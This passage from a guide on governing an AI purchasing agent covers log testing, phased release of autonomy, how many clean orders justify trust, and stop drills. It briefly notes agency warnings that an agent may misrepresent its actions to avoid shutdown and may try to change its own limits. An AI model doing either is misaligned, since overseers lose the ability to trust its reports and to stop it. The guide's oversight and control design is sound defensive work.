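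A test of the records should include a rejected order, a retry after a timeout, a run that involved two agents and a normal order chosen at random, because testing only one easy order would prove little. In one case, the company should remove an entry from a copy of the records and see whether the reviewer notices.

An accountant's search tools will affect what she finds in the logs. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched artificial logs for particular rule checks, every result from a search by field was relevant, compared with 1.3 percent of the results from a plain text search. For records of delegation, 7.7 percent of the text search results were relevant. If the accountant has two hours and only a text search, she could spend that time discarding irrelevant lines.

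A wrong answer marked "established" is the worst result, because the company might discipline the wrong person or accuse a supplier unfairly. An "unknown" is easier to fix. For example, if she can't tell whether the buyer saw the price warning on order 7731, the approval system probably recorded the click but not what was on the screen, and the team can correct that before the next dispute. The company should run the test before launch and again after it changes the agent, the gateway or a supplier's logging settings.

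## Widening, narrowing and stopping an agent's authority

Once its agents leave reliable traces, the manufacturer can use those traces to decide how much each agent may do without involving a buyer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend starting agents with little access and autonomy, adding more in phases, and taking some back after failures. They don't specify how much evidence each phase needs, so the manufacturer has to decide.

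### Four stages of release

In this invented plan, each kind of action moves through the stages separately. Reorders of listed parts might reach the last stage within a few months, while first orders from new suppliers might never reach it.

| Stage | What the ordering agent does | Evidence for moving on | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Records the order it would place, while buyers work without seeing it | A third person has explained every disagreement in 400 orders, and none points to an unfixed fault | Head of purchasing |
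| Propose | Drafts an order, which a buyer checks and enters herself | The approval gate passes its acceptance tests, and buyers catch at least 60 percent of planted errors | Head of purchasing and the gateway's administrator |
| Act with approval | Submits orders that the gate holds for a buyer | No errors in 299 independently checked orders of the kind to be released | Finance director |
| Act within limits | Places orders up to $4,000 alone | Weekly samples and supplier statements still support the limit | Finance director, every six months |

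Observation gives unusually good evidence because the buyer chooses without seeing the agent's answer, whereas at the next stage she may just copy its draft. But only later stages can test how the agent handles a timed-out order or a supplier's refusal.

IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses of agents, product teams plan the phased rollout, and security teams define the baseline protections. A sensible addition is that nobody who benefits from faster purchasing should judge the evidence alone. The signed record should name the action, the limit, the agent's version and the date the permission lapses.

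GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has released coding agents in a similar way, according to IMDA's framework. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two agents, for use only on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. A second phase, just beginning in May 2026, extends access to other agencies and then to contractors. GovTech also found that constant approval requests tired its developers, so it now lets them run some commands without approval inside an isolated environment. The case study shows the order of the steps more clearly than the evidence for them, because it doesn't give error rates or say what result would have delayed the second phase.

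MSD, the pharmaceutical company, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, with heavier review at each higher level. Before it enables the highest levels, it is installing software at its AI gateway to enforce its rules. The manufacturer should also install its enforcement software first, because a spending limit is of little use if the agent starts buying before the software can enforce it.

### How many clean orders are enough

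Suppose each order has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong. The chance that *n* orders in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude an error rate of *p* or more at 95 percent confidence, the clean run must be long enough that an agent with that error rate would produce it no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 1 percent, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 orders. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate.

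| Error rate to exclude | Clean orders needed | If staff check all 400 orders a week | If one person checks for 15 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | Under one week | 4 weeks |
| 0.5% or more | 598 | 1.5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 7.5 weeks | 40 weeks |

The last column assumes each check takes 12 minutes. The 299 checks take about 60 hours in total at either pace, but the faster trial needs more people working at once.

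The company must set the length of the test before it starts. If it instead restarts the count after every error and releases the agent after 299 clean orders in a row, an agent that gets 1 percent of its orders wrong would pass after about 1,900 orders on average, or less than five weeks, without improving. A company that wants to tolerate one error should plan from the start to check 473 orders instead of 299. Restarting the count is reasonable after a real repair, but someone should be able to name what changed.

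*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum results before the runs. It keeps measures such as task success, rule compliance and recovery from errors separate instead of combining them into one score. A combined score could hide from the manufacturer that an agent which always finds the right price sometimes tries to change its own limits.

The checked orders also have to resemble the ones the company wants to release without approval. Hundreds of correct $300 orders are weak evidence about larger orders if the larger ones involve custom parts. Under the expected-loss rule, cutting the error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent would justify raising the approval threshold from $4,000 to $8,000. Only 40 orders a week exceed $4,000, so collecting 598 of them would take 15 weeks.

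### When a clean run misleads

The calculation assumes that every error is found, but checkers miss some. If they catch 60 percent of wrong orders, a company needs 498 orders with no detected errors to rule out a 1 percent error rate. If they catch only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it needs 2,202. An ordinary approval therefore shouldn't count as a check. Someone needs to compare the order with the contract, the stock record and the planner's request, preferably without knowing what the agent decided.

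The evidence is weaker still when errors tend to occur together. Suppose the 299 orders went to 20 suppliers, and the agent either reads a supplier's price list correctly or gets every order from that supplier wrong. The company then has only 20 independent cases, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 14 percent. Real orders will usually fall between this case and one where errors are fully independent. Spreading the checks across suppliers, part types and weeks helps more than checking another hundred orders in the same bracket.

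A trial without errors is also evidence only of how the agent performs under the conditions of that trial. A trial in a quiet August may include no shortages, substitute parts or price rises. Fraud is even harder to test for, because a criminal can supply good brackets for two months and send a false invoice after the company relaxes its checks.

No realistic trial can rule out rare, very large losses. In the earlier example, an agent that makes a $1 million mistake in one order in 100,000 has a 97 percent chance of completing 2,995 orders without making it. Ruling out that error rate would take about 300,000 clean orders, or more than 14 years of purchasing, so a clean trial does not justify lifting the hard limit on such orders.

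The company also gathers evidence more slowly once the agent acts alone. If finance checks 20 random orders a week, it needs 15 weeks to check another 299. If the error rate jumps to 5 percent, a week's sample has only a 64 percent chance of including at least one wrong order. This is a good reason to widen authority in small steps and continue the full checks for a few weeks after each one.

### How reliably agents repeat a task

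An agent can complete a task correctly and later fail at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examined agents that work through a computer's screen, running each task ten times. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 percent.

These figures mean that the agent always completed roughly 36 percent of the tasks, never completed 22 percent and sometimes completed 42 percent. The last group is the most troublesome for a company. A demonstration would quickly expose a task that the agent can never do, but could easily miss the problem with a task that works seven times in ten. The study attributes the inconsistency to randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour. The manufacturer can reduce ambiguity, for instance by stating whether "cheapest" includes delivery.

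Purchasing rarely repeats exactly the same task, since each order has its own part, quantity and supplier. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It tested agents on ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Each type of task had ten versions, which required the same operation but used different records and values. An agent that used a set of predefined tools completed at least one version for 33 to 55 percent of the task types, depending on the model. It did not complete all ten versions of any task type with any of the four models.

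That result concerns one design, which the paper presents as having a particular weakness, so it shouldn't be generalized to every business agent. Both studies date from April 2026, and newer models may well do better. The studies are still a strong reason for a company to test agents repeatedly on its own work.

The manufacturer could take 30 past orders, including some awkward ones, and run each ten times on a test system. It should report how many of the 30 the agent got right every time, because an average of 95 percent could mean that three orders fail half the time. The 300 runs don't count as 300 independent cases in the earlier calculation, since they cover only 30 orders.

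The runs should also show how the agent reached its answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between consistent outcomes, consistent sequences of actions and consistent resource use. An ordering agent might propose the correct price in all ten runs but open the contract in only six. In the other four, it probably relied on an old price that was still correct, and it will be wrong when the contract changes.

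### PegasusAI Studio's decision to wait

A scientific computing project offers a useful example of developers who kept their approvals even though the agent had done well. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a system in which AI agents help researchers build, run and repair large computations on shared machines. It has three levels of autonomy:

- **Assist:** the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies.
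- **Approve:** the agent makes changes itself, but needs confirmation for riskier ones.
- **Autopilot:** the agent acts without confirmation.

The default is "approve", and the team has not moved any class of action to "autopilot". In practice, the agent can already read logs and edit files inside the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could alter the agent's permission settings. It must also ask before submitting any computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

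In one case, a computation that reconstructs images of a black hole failed twice. The agent found that three of the four software packages the computation needed had not built correctly, and rebuilt them with the user's approval. The next run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. After a success like that, a company might be tempted to let the agent resubmit repaired work on its own.

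Thareja and colleagues hold back because they want evidence that the agent can reliably carry out a class of action without human correction. To collect it, their system records whether the user asked the agent for help after a failed computation, whether the user reran the work and how that run ended. It then prompts the user to say whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. When they wrote the paper, they had no feedback data to evaluate, and most users were the system's developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software. They had also chosen the case studies themselves.

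Their caution seems right. The manufacturer would be in the same position if its purchasing team had tried the agent on a dozen orders that the team picked itself. The manufacturer could also use the follow-up question, asking the planner after each delivery whether the right parts arrived, since buyers seldom learn that from the order itself.

### Changes that call for closer review

An agent's permissions may no longer be suitable if the evidence behind them is out of date. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes require a new review, including changes to models, tools, the business, the agent's performance and regulation. The manufacturer's rules might look like this.

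| Change | What could go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour may differ, including on tasks it used to do well | Replay the 30 test orders, then hold all orders for approval until 299 new ones are clean |
| New tool | Its output can influence every later step | Repeat the access tests and hold orders that depend on it |
| New supplier | Unfamiliar units, terms or price lists | Hold that supplier's orders until buyers have checked several deliveries and invoices |
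| New data source | Missing fields, or old prices that look current | Run it beside the old source and explain the differences |
| New instruction | A small change in wording affects many orders | Replay the test orders and compare the choices before using it |

IMDA would give model updates a full review and minor changes, such as prompt refinements, a lighter one. A lighter review is sensible for correcting a typing error, but the length of an edit is a bad measure of its importance. For example, replacing "lowest delivered price" with "fastest delivery" in a purchasing agent's prompt could change the supplier on half the orders.

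Suppliers may update a model without asking, so the gateway should compare the version in use with the version named in the signed permission and hold orders if they differ. If the supplier doesn't disclose the version, replaying a few test orders every night might reveal a change.

A company should be quicker to narrow an agent's authority than to widen it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, two wrong orders in a week's sample could make the gateway hold every order until the finance director has seen an explanation. Any buyer should also be able to impose this restriction without a manager's agreement. If she needs that agreement, she may wait until she is certain, and by then the agent may have placed another fifty orders.

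The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to one that worked. A rollback restores the software but doesn't undo the orders, and the old version may not suit the new price list. The manufacturer should therefore restart the old version with approvals turned on.

### What a stop has to accomplish

The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of 30 products. Four products that could run autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms offered only a way to stop all agents or withdraw the deployed one.

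Some of these products may have had undocumented controls, or may have added controls since 2025, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration. A company-wide stop control is less useful than it sounds, because staff will hesitate to stop every agent over one suspicious order.

The manufacturer shouldn't depend on the product's stop button. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and an ordinary fault could also prevent it from responding. The stop should therefore work at the gateway and in the purchasing system, whether or not the agent cooperates.

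The gateway suspends the identities of the agent and any helpers it has created. The purchasing system separately rejects their orders, in case one of them can bypass the gateway. Staff keep the traces and the agent's memory for the investigation.

Revoking an agent's credential may not stop orders that are already approved, because another account sends them from a queue. The company has to freeze that queue and void the approvals. It also has to redirect the purchasing mailbox to a buyer. Otherwise the agent could restart on Thursday, work through two days of old emails and order parts that people have already bought.

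Stopping an agent can leave transactions half-finished. If an order timed out just before the stop, a buyer should ask the supplier whether it was received before entering it again. The agent may also have sent an order without recording it in the stock plan, which would lead a planner to request the same parts again.

Once a supplier has accepted an agent's order, buyers have to negotiate, return the goods or find a use for them. If the agent promised a supplier next year's business, a person has to send a correction.

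A stop can also be too broad. The agencies recommend designing agents to keep some functions running when others fail. If only the ordering agent is suspect, the quotation agent could continue to file prices while buyers place the orders. If the company suspects an attack through supplier emails, it should stop the quotation agent too.

All of this assumes that staff can still do the purchasing themselves. IMDA warns that they may lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over entry-level work, and may then be unable to run a critical process when the agents are unavailable. If placing an order by hand takes 15 minutes, the 400 weekly orders would take 100 hours, and two buyers with 30 hours each could place only 240. The planners therefore need a list of the parts whose shortage would halt production soonest, stored outside the agent's memory.

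The buyers could also place every order by hand for one day a month while the agent only observes. This would keep them in practice, show new staff how purchasing works and give the company new, independently made orders to compare with the agent's.

### A stop drill for the purchasing agent

The manufacturer runs its first drill on a copy of the purchasing system, with test accounts in place of suppliers. The drill repeats the earlier fastener mix-up, which turned $360 orders into $3,600 orders. The organiser has prepared 12 orders at different points in the process. At 10:00 she shows one of them to the buyer on duty and gives no other information.

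| State at 10:00 | Orders | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | 5 | Freeze them, then review each against the planner's request |
| Approved but still in the queue | 2 | Void the approvals and confirm that neither order goes out |
| Timed out | 1 | Ask the supplier whether it arrived |
| Sent but not yet accepted | 3 | Cancel any that are wrong and obtain confirmation |
| Accepted by the supplier | 1 | Telephone the supplier to reduce or return the order |

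The target is to block new orders within ten minutes. At its usual pace, the agent could place two more in that time, worth up to $8,000. A faulty agent may work much faster, so the gateway should also limit orders per hour.

In this invented drill, the buyer suspends the agent at 10:04. The organiser then sends an order straight to the purchasing system with the agent's credential, and the system correctly refuses it. But at 10:09 the two approved orders go out, because the approval queue runs under a different account and nobody has frozen it. The team accounts for all 12 orders by 10:40, and the buyers spend the afternoon placing 20 urgent orders by hand. They find that one buyer can no longer create orders, because an access review removed that permission after the agent took over.

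A test that only pressed the stop button would not have revealed either fault. The company changes the stop so that it also freezes the queue. It restores the buyer's permission and repeats the drill a week later. After that, it runs a drill every six months, including one at night, and another after any major change to the gateway.

The drill should include the restart. The buyer can stop the agent without asking anyone, but the finance director has to sign for the restart, after someone has explained the fault and reconciled the 12 orders. The agent then restarts with every order held for approval, and its count of clean orders goes back to zero.
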